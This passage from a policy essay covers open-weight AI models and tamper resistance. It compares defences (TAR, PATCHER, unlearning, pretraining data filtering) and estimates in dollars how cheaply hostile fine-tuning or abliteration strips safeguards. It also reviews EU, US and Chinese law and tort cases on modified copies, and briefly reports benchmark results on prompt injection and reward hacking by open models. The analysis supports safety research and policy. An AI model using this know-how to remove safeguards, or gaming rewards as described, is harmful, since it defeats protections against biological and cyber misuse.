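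Z.AI's endorsement of this standard is significant because the Chinese open-weight developer mentioned no tampering evaluations in its 2025 documents for GLM-4.5. But the framework appeared about three months after GLM-5.3, and it describes what developers should do. Z.AI's reporting on its next open model will be better evidence. If the company publishes the results of its own adversarial fine-tuning, including unflattering ones, the standard has started to affect behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard for open releases in early 2026, and one company's adoption would not create one.

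### Whether outside testers modify the models

Outside tests probably affect a developer's reputation more than its own reports do, because customers and journalists have less reason to discount them. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, it measures reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), ideological bias and prompt injection (hiding an attacker's instructions in material the model processes), among other things. Prompt injection succeeded against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were also among the worst for reward hacking.

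All of these results are for models as their developers supply them. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a business hosting an open-weight model wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". He hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. If it does, developers will compete on the default behaviour of their official checkpoints, as one would expect from the argument about surface refusals. Kolter knows about the problem of modified copies, since he co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with Casper. The tracker presumably leaves out such copies because it serves businesses that choose a model for their own use.

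Those businesses could use at least one kind of durability score, because many of them fine-tune the models they host. Dombrowski and colleagues' software already includes a suitable test, which fine-tunes a model on 50 or 1,000 examples with safe answers and checks how its behaviour has changed. A tracker could run this test on every open-weight model it covers and publish the change beside the default score.

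Government testers have mostly examined official checkpoints too. For example, CAISI's refusal results for DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 came from jailbreak prompts. UK AISI has studied hostile fine-tuning in its joint research on data filtering, but that research compares protection methods rather than companies' releases.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the Trump administration's newer voluntary safety review of AI models, but that it apparently excludes open-weight ones. The exclusion would apply to models from American developers such as Meta as well as to the Chinese models that many American startups use. If MacCarthy is right, the programme reviews only models that developers can still correct after release.

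Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 is the most prominent outside test of a modified commercial model, and Anthropic competes with that model's developer. Academic researchers test modified models more systematically. Hossain and colleagues created their benchmark because earlier studies used different data, measures and attacks, which made their results hard to compare. They score 21 named models after tampering, so journalists or customers could in principle rank developers by those scores.

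The ranking would not yet reward developers much, because at least one attack made each of the 21 models highly compliant. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute gave every open-weight developer the same entry. A developer gains from a test only if stronger safeguards produce a visibly better result. Testers could show such differences by reporting how many training steps, or how much money, it takes to reach a given level of harmful compliance. A model whose safeguards cost $5,000 to remove would then look better than one whose safeguards cost $50 to remove, even though neither would stop a determined attacker.

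### Other reasons for the lack of tests

A developer may have run a tampering evaluation that its model card doesn't mention. Casper and colleagues say so about their own survey, and Meta's unpublished weapons assessments show that companies sometimes test more than they disclose. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* raised the same difficulty in December 2025, when the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model mentioned no safety testing before release. The newsletter said that skipping such tests would be "extremely irresponsible", but that DeepSeek might have run them and kept the results private. It also said the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

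Outsiders can't see test results that stay inside a company, so unreported tests don't weaken the premise about visibility. The conclusion that developers spend little on lasting safeguards is harder to establish from documents alone, because a company might be doing serious work on tamper resistance without describing it. This seems unlikely for most developers, since a safeguard that worked would be worth advertising, but the surveys cannot rule it out.

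Where developers don't test modified models, diffuse blame is only one possible cause. Casper and colleagues suggest that effective methods may not be ready. There is no agreed procedure for a tampering evaluation, and an attacker can vary the training data, the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the training algorithm. Testing every combination would take too much computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

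A developer could also reasonably see little point in testing whether a model's refusals can be removed if everyone knows that someone can do it in an afternoon. This reasoning doesn't apply to tests for dangerous knowledge. Wallace and colleagues wanted to learn how capable gpt-oss could become in an attacker's hands, and the answer was not obvious in advance.

Cost only partly explains why developers don't report tests of modified models. OpenAI's study needed specialists, purpose-built training environments and comparisons with many models, which a small developer might struggle to repeat. A basic test is much cheaper. Dombrowski and colleagues' free software can fine-tune or abliterate models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end chips. Any organisation that can train a model of that size can afford such a test, so lack of money is an unlikely reason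 for a large developer to omit it.

Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering evaluations, developers have a reason to "game evaluations with superficial safeguards", and they describe private companies' incentives to develop robust safeguards as currently limited. They also say that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety research. Developers that do this are partly responsible for the difficulty of assessing their models' tamper resistance.

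Publishing a tampering evaluation can also make a developer easier to blame. The experiments on indirect harm suggest that people excuse a company less if it could have foreseen the result. A developer that has published a study of its own model under malicious fine-tuning can hardly claim that modification was unforeseeable. Zhang uses OpenAI's figures to argue that open-weight models already have worrying biological abilities, and reports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss could add to them. Critics had no comparable admission to cite from developers that published no such study.

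## What tamper resistance costs and how long it holds

Critics can fairly blame a developer for easily removed safeguards only if it could have built better ones. One reply is that no developer could, because the technique doesn't exist. Researchers have tested enough defences to show that this depends on what the developer wants to protect. Nobody has made a model's refusals last, but developers can cheaply keep knowledge of some dangerous subjects out of a model, and that knowledge stays out through a moderate amount of hostile fine-tuning.

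### Training against simulated modification

Developers can make refusals last longer by simulating the attack during training. They fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, as a modifier would, and then adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a well-known method of this kind from 2024.

Simulating attacks during training takes a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which proposes a successor to TAR called PATCHER, explains that TAR simulates a new attack for every adjustment to the original model. A developer who wants to make 1,000 adjustments and prepare for attacks of 100 steps must run 100,000 steps of simulated attack. Preparing for attacks of 10,000 steps would take 10 million. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison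 because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate.

The results have not justified the expense. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that TAR's creators had published. Its worst harmfulness score after tampering was 0.76, against 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR also cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 0.45 to 0.18, a loss few businesses would accept. About 0.08 of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

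Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models of about the same size. Two defences cut the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test below 0.1 but left them highly harmful after tampering. Four others barely changed the outcome on two of the models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack that ran for at most 64 steps on data containing only 2% harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. When a business customises a model on imperfect data, the process resembles this weak attack more than a determined one. So developers may already be able to offer some customers models that still refuse harmful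 requests after ordinary customisation, even though the same defences left harmfulness scores of at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

PATCHER reduces the computation needed for rehearsal by reusing each simulated attack. It records how far the attack moved the model's weights, then makes many adjustments against that same shift. In the example above, using each attack for 20 adjustments would cut 100,000 simulated steps to 5,000. The paper reports that, after tampering, harmful requests succeeded 53% to 68% less often than with the next best method, which was ordinary fine-tuning with no special defence. Those figures come from fine-tuning on one set of harmful examples. When the researchers used a different set, the success rate on one of their tests fell only from 76% to 71%. TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning throughout. The main experiments used a model of 1.5 billion parameters,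 so PATCHER's results are promising at small scale, but there is little evidence about how it performs on large models.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, so that someone who strips its refusals gains less. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that its internal activity stays the same on harmless text but shifts in an unrelated direction on dangerous text. The shift is meant to scramble the processing that would produce an answer.

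Developers would find circuit breaking convenient because they can apply it after pretraining without changing the training data. When O'Brien and colleagues compared it with data filtering, it did little harm to the model's general abilities and suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did, as long as nobody changed the weights.

Casper and colleagues report that people have consistently undone unlearning within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even the best defences added after pretraining have withstood only several hundred steps in independent tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that removing safeguards takes dozens of training examples and a few minutes. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, so a customer could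 undo it by accident.

Their explanation is that unlearning, like refusal training, leaves the knowledge acquired in pretraining largely intact. They also tried to replace dangerous knowledge by mixing deliberately false biology documents into the last stage of training. These documents often raised the model's score on questions about biological threats, perhaps because familiarity with the vocabulary made it better at guessing.

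### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Pretraining data filtering avoids this problem because the model has no stored knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Before training, they searched every document for 6,178 technical terms linked to biological threats, and about 8% of the documents contained two or more. The strict version of the filter removed all of these documents. A milder version used a small language model to identify the harmless ones and kept those in the training data.

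The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the target subject but about as well on others. On multiple-choice questions about biological threats, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 37%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored near chance. Across four tests of general ability, the filtered models averaged 55.5% to 57.9%, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model.

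O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biological threat texts for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. The UK AI Security Institute bases its report of a tenfold advantage over defences applied later in training on this result. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. Its share of chip time may be higher, since the filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half. That is up to 2,880 chip-hours, or roughly 18% of the approximately 15,600 used to train one model. But a developer can use the filtered dataset for many models, and O'Brien and colleagues expect further work to reduce the compute required.

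Filtering also hurts people who need the missing knowledge, such as virologists and vaccine companies. In two sets of labelled documents, 42% to 56% of the documents that the keyword search flagged were harmless. General tests would not show whether a filtered model had become less useful to these users. They could add the knowledge back by fine-tuning, but a strong safeguard would make that slower for them as well as for attackers.

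According to the UK AI Security Institute, researchers at Anthropic also reduced harmful capabilities by filtering training data while keeping beneficial ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that developers can remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, cheaply and without perfect labels. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models that process protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at predicting them but did no damage elsewhere.

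Glarou and Jaggi go further with a method they call suppression, which trains the model against learning a subject during pretraining. They tested it in a model of about 1 billion parameters, with medical knowledge standing in for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens of medical text. A model with suppression took 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many but only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

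Knowing that a model was filtered tells you little about its resistance, as the gap between 100,000 tokens in that study and 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* shows. The two studies used different model sizes, subjects and definitions of recovery, so their results don't contradict each other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a theoretical reason to expect such variation. Even a perfect filter guarantees only that the weights contain nothing from the excluded documents. The model may still learn quickly from similar documents later, because general knowledge can make a new subject easy to pick up.

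### Where filtering doesn't work

In its tampering evaluation, OpenAI reported that filtering training data did little for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues infer that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring technical capabilities, but that its results may depend on how a developer does it. The evidence they review suggests that filtering can produce a durable safeguard when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes only a narrow scientific topic.

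Data filtering is particularly poorly suited to cyber skills. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities so intertwined that nobody knows whether filtering can separate them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that its classifier looks for text on related subjects, whereas an ideal filter would remove the text that makes a model more capable of causing harm. For hacking, related subjects would include much of the programming material that makes a model worth using.

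Hossain and colleagues studied defences meant to make refusals last and did not test filtering, so their finding that no defence resists every attack applies to refusals and does not contradict the *Deep Ignorance* results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to some attacks, but no combination resisted every attack they tried.

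| Defence | Size of model tested | How much hostile fine-tuning it withstood | Effect on ordinary abilities | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 8 billion parameters | Little: worst harmfulness after attack fell from 0.88 to 0.76 | Knowledge and reasoning score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 | A new simulated attack for every adjustment |
| Unlearning | 6.9 billion, for circuit breaking | Dozens of steps; several hundred for the best defences added after pretraining | Minor for circuit breaking | Extra training of a finished model |
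| Pretraining data filtering | 6.9 billion | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | No loss on general tests | Under 1% of training computation, and possibly more in chip time |

### The price of a barrier

The 10,000-step attack that undid the filter took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $200 at $6 per chip-hour. That cost can be used to estimate roughly how long such a barrier would last.

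Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these trends reduce the cost of reaching that performance by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If a government wants the cost of breaking a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years, while it improves other defences such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, breaking the safeguard today must cost about $740,000 ($10,000 × 4.2³).

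| Yearly fall in costs | Cost to break today for a barrier above $10,000 in three years | Multiple of $200 | What a $200 barrier would cost to break in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (cheaper hardware only) | About $27,000 | 137 | About $73 |
| 4.2 times (hardware and algorithms) | About $740,000 | 3,700 | Under $3 |

A barrier of $27,000 would last three years if only hardware improved, but only a little over eight months at the faster rate. That rate may be too pessimistic, because the threefold figure describes how quickly it becomes cheaper to train a model to a given standard, and nobody has shown that undoing a safeguard becomes cheaper at the same pace. Algorithms also tend to improve in jumps, so a smooth rate could be too high or too low over three years.

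The $200 starting point is also uncertain. It is the price of the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and it may be too low because the filtered models still substantially resisted that attack. But the researchers warn that other forms of tampering could work better than theirs, so it may instead be too high. The figure also leaves out the cost of obtaining suitable text, which could be a much higher barrier than computing for the first modifier and would not fall with cheaper chips.

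The cost of training a similar model without the filter also limits how expensive a barrier can be, because nobody would pay more than that to restore a missing ability. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 15,600 chip-hours, or roughly $94,000 at the same $6 an hour. A $740,000 barrier is therefore impossible for a model of that size, however good the technique becomes. The limit is lower still if another developer has already published an equally capable model with no filter, since a modifier can download that one.

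### Whether larger models are harder to retrain

The models that cause most concern are far bigger than 6.9 billion parameters. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion. What matters for them is how the cost of undoing a safeguard grows with size, which a simple formula can describe:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost for a model with N parameters, and k sets how fast the cost rises with size. Each token of fine-tuning takes computing roughly proportional to the model's size. If a larger model needed the same number of tokens, k would be 1, and a barrier that cost $200 at 7 billion parameters would cost $2,000 at 70 billion and $20,000 at 700 billion. k would be above 1 if larger models needed more tokens and below 1 if they needed fewer.

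Starting from $200, the formula gives the value of k that would keep the barrier above $10,000 for three years.

| Model size | k needed if costs fall 1.4 times a year | k needed if costs fall 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion parameters | 1.1 | 1.8 |

At 700 billion parameters and the slower rate, filtering would nearly be good enough if the number of tokens needed for retraining stayed constant as models grew. In every other case, retraining a larger model would have to take many more tokens.

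The evidence on this is limited. In the study of protein models, which ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost of recovering the missing ability rose with size. That is encouraging, but any value of k above zero would produce a rising cost. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But it warns that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. It calls for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues raise the same worry, since larger models generally learn more from less data. Glarou and Jaggi say that their scaling trends, from models of up to about 1 billion parameters, may not extend to larger models or to dangerous subjects.

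Independent researchers can rarely settle this, because each test requires pretraining a large model at least twice, with and without the filter. *Deep Ignorance* did all its pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, and its models were not competitive with others of their size. A developer already planning to train a large model could run the comparison on a series of smaller versions at modest extra cost, and the results would be valuable to everyone else.

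### Missing technique or missing incentive

The reply that the technique doesn't exist yet is largely right for refusals. No published defence makes a model keep refusing under determined fine-tuning, and those that come closest either damage the model or have only been shown to work on small ones. Even a developer that bore all the blame for modified copies could not make refusals durable today. The same is true of safeguards against hacking, where the obvious one would remove some of the skills customers want. No developer can promise that getting a model to help with a dangerous subject would cost an attacker hundreds of thousands of dollars, since the best published result is closer to $200.

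For knowledge of biological weapons, the reply is much weaker. Filtering costs little, doesn't measurably reduce general abilities and resists tampering more than ten times longer than the alternatives. A careless or poorly funded modifier has to work harder to undo it and may lack the right data. In the worked example, a cheap safeguard that barely limits customers' flexibility is worth building even for a developer that bears only a small share of the blame. If developers still don't build it, they probably expect almost no blame for modified copies, or doubt that anyone would notice the improvement.

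It is harder to tell whether developers build tamper-resistant safeguards. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but have published too little detail for outsiders to judge how durable the resulting safeguards are.

Timing excuses some of the missing documentation. *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, and developers have to filter data before pretraining begins, so its results came too late for models published that autumn but were available to developers that began pretraining in 2026. If those developers' documentation still omits the size of the filter and the resistance it achieved, the state of the technology will no longer explain the omission.

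## Whether the law reaches the original developer

Filtering training data is an inexpensive safeguard against models helping with biological weapons, and the law could give developers a reason to use it. A regulator could require safeguards that survive modification, or a court could make developers pay for harm that modified copies cause. Either approach works only if it covers modified copies and developers can't satisfy it with a written policy.

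### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules now in force for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Most of these rules apply to the provider, the organisation that develops a model and places it on the European market under its own name. Offering a model as a free download counts as placing it on the market, and the rules also cover companies outside Europe that release models there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

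Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements if anyone may use, change and redistribute the model for free, and if the weights and basic information about the model are public. This exemption makes publishing the weights cheaper, but it does not depend on how well the model's safeguards hold up. None of the remaining duties covers modified copies.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

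A modifier can also become a provider, but this rarely happens. The guidelines apply the label when a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold is one third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less, and abliteration involves no retraining. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the model's pretraining, so it would have had to be about 600 times as long to reach the threshold.

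The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without excessive regulation. One could argue that stripping the refusals from a dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing that takes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, the original developer will usually be the only party with duties for the model itself, although companies that build modified copies into products may have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

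The exemption may also discourage developers from using licences to control modifiers. Under the guidelines, a licence is not truly open if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for some purposes, but it can include proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria. Z.AI's requirement that the largest cloud companies pass a security review might or might not qualify as such a safety restriction, though GLM-5.3 may well be capable enough to lose the exemption anyway.

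### The Code's rule on fine-tuning attacks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out how providers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

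The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. It comes closer than any other rule in force to requiring tamper resistance:

- Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks as one example, and developers must take their release strategy into account.
- Developers must test whether safeguards survive such attacks, as thoroughly as their decision to release the model depends on those safeguards.
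- Tests of dangerous abilities must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, which can mean fine-tuning it.
- Developers must treat guardrails that attackers can remove as a possible source of risk.
- If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release the model until it has reduced that risk.

Under these rules, a developer could not justify publishing a dangerous model's weights by pointing to refusals that anyone can quickly remove. The Code also defines "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards when those versions contribute to the risk.

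However, the Code does not say how many training steps or how much spending a safeguard must withstand to be "sufficiently robust", and each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer that finds its model harmless even without safeguards, as OpenAI in effect did with gpt-oss, can comply without building any tamper resistance. The Code's examples of safeguards include data filtering, but also refusal training, filters on a hosted service and delaying the release of the weights.

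Developers also gain little public credit for complying. They send their full results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can still reward a durable safeguard by accepting the release, but customers comparing two models may learn nothing about the results.

The incident rules could have more effect on blame. A signatory must report serious harm that its model contributed to, directly or indirectly, and describe any safeguards that someone bypassed. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. It must also help modifiers, deployers and users report incidents. These rules could connect harm from a modified copy to the original developer even when journalists would not. In the worked example, easier tracing would raise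 the developer's share of blame, though only for harms the developer learns about.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline covers Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, but not gpt-oss, which came out a few days after the cut-off.

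Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Recalling an open-weight model could stop further distribution but would not reach existing copies, so the threat matters mainly before release, when the developer is deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

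So far the AI Office has sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead reports that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety and security measures, and adds that the recipients included Chinese companies. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

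Arab48 notes that such a request does not establish a breach. If Mondaq's account is right, the larger group received questions about paperwork. The safety questions may matter more for tamper resistance, because the AI Office could use them to ask how long an open-weight model's safeguards last. An order or fine based on the answer would be the first sign that the Code's rule on fine-tuning attacks has practical force.

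### American laws and the attempt to cover modified copies

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have gone further. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The developer would have been responsible for both the original model and certain derivatives, including copies changed without fine-tuning, such as abliterated ones, and copies with only limited fine-tuning. A modifier who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model.

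California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models and derivatives of them from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. A developer that had filtered its training data could have cited this as evidence of reasonable care. This makes the bill the clearest attempt so far to write the missing incentive for tamper resistance into law.

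Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that developers cannot predict every use of their models and that the bill would harm open-source work. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, argued that laws should regulate harmful applications instead of general-purpose technology. Critics also feared the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, although the final text limited this to copies the developer controlled.

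Li's objection is strong when a modifier finds an unexpected use for a model, but weaker when someone removes the model's refusals, because any developer can predict that at release. It is harder to say what the developer could do about it. No durable safeguard exists against misuse for hacking, so reasonable care there might have meant keeping the weights closed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The veto therefore left open whether a state can make developers responsible for modified copies.

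California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Releasing a model for others to modify counts as deployment, so publishing the weights does not avoid the law. The law sets no minimum level of tamper resistance, so a developer can comply with a framework that says little about modified copies. A developer that promises tampering evaluations and breaks that promise can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

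New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's act was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better safety measures could have prevented the harm. This test fits modified copies well, because it would excuse a developer when no better safeguard existed but not when it had ignored a cheap one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead of the prohibition.

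There is no equivalent federal law. *Beyond the Binary* notes that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting in January 2025. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it can improve a developer's reputation for care but cannot make the developer legally responsible for a modified copy.

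### China's rules

Many of the most capable open-weight models come from China, so Chinese law could affect their safeguards more than any American statute. China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to both open and closed models. But *Beyond the Binary* finds that the rules focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on the particular problems of advanced AI.

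The Measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a modified copy as a public chatbot there is responsible for the chatbot's output, but the rules do not cover a foreign user who modifies the weights and uses them abroad. The Measures therefore give the original developer a strong legal reason to control the output of its own Chinese service, but little reason to make the downloadable version hard to alter.

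### Removed safety guards

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, could apply to developers without a new statute. American courts have not settled whether AI models are products, but they have decided closely comparable cases about altered machinery. In these cases, an employer removes a machine's safety guard, a worker is injured, and the court decides whether the manufacturer shares the blame.

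In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a 17-year-old worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine. The manufacturer had fitted a safety gate that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. The worker's employer had cut a hole in the gate because its production process required it, and there was evidence that the manufacturer knew of the problem. A jury assigned 40% of the blame to the manufacturer and 60% to the employer, but New York's highest court overturned the verdict. It held that a manufacturer is not responsible for a substantial modification that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable" that modification was, a rule known as the substantial-modification defence.

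If courts applied *Robinson* to open weights, a developer could defeat a design-defect claim by showing that the modifier had removed the model's refusals. In the worked example, the developer's share of blame in these cases would fall to zero, even if it had known that removing the refusals would take only minutes.

*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) narrowed this protection. Another 17-year-old injured his hand, this time in a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that many customers removed the guards, but the grinder had no warning against using it without one. The same court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable modification even when *Robinson* blocked a claim about the design. The jury assigned 5% of the blame to Hobart and 95% to the employer. A further trial then reduced the award to account for the worker's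 own share of the blame.

A duty to warn would do little for tamper resistance, because a developer could satisfy it with one sentence in the model card. The warning might help an honest business that weakens a model's refusals by accident, but a criminal who wants to remove them would ignore it, and the victim of a cyberattack would never see it.

New York also recognises a limit on *Robinson* that could matter more. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift for use without the guard. A victim could argue that a developer does something similar by publishing weights for people to change. The developer would reply that it invited customisation, not the removal of its safeguards. That reply would be weaker if its licence and publicity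 encouraged every kind of modification.

Other states give more weight to foreseeability, and many also ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Under that test, the state of the technology matters as much as the modifier's conduct. A victim of a biological weapons attack could point to pretraining data filtering as a cheap alternative, but a victim of hacking would struggle to name one. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) warns that developers that neglect leading safety practices, including robust safeguards against misuse, may substantially increase their exposure to liability. Still, a victim would have to prove which model the attacker used and that a better safeguard would have prevented the harm.

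The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but an open-weight developer that uses its release to sell other services might not qualify for that exclusion. Even then, liability could move to whoever modifies the model, because someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the modified version.

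### When the person who causes harm cannot pay

Making modifiers and users pay for the harm they cause works only if they have the money. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied who should pay when someone uses a product to injure a third person. If users can pay in full, holding only them liable is most efficient, because they will take care and will pay more for a safer product that reduces their expected costs.

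Holding users liable gives manufacturers too little incentive to add safeguards when users cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage but owns only $50,000. The expected harm is $10,000, of which the user would pay $500. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, but the user would pay at most $250 for it. If the safeguard costs $2,000, no manufacturer will build it, even though it would prevent more harm than it costs.

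Hay and Spier found that, when all users are alike and cannot fully pay for the harm they cause, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer pay the rest. In the example, the manufacturer would expect to owe $9,500 without the safeguard and $4,750 with it, so spending $2,000 on the safeguard would save it money. A rule like this fits anonymous modifiers and offline users, who are often both impossible to find and unable to pay.

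The case for holding the manufacturer liable is weaker when some users are more dangerous than others. A manufacturer that has to pay for harm caused by a few dangerous customers may raise prices for everyone and lose harmless customers who value the product. Hay and Spier found that holding only consumers liable can then be more efficient. Open-weight models have a large, mixed group of users, most of them presumably harmless, and a developer that gives its model away can't recover the cost by raising its price. It would have to pay out of its other income, improve the model's safeguards or stop publishing.

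### Regulating the companies that adapt a model

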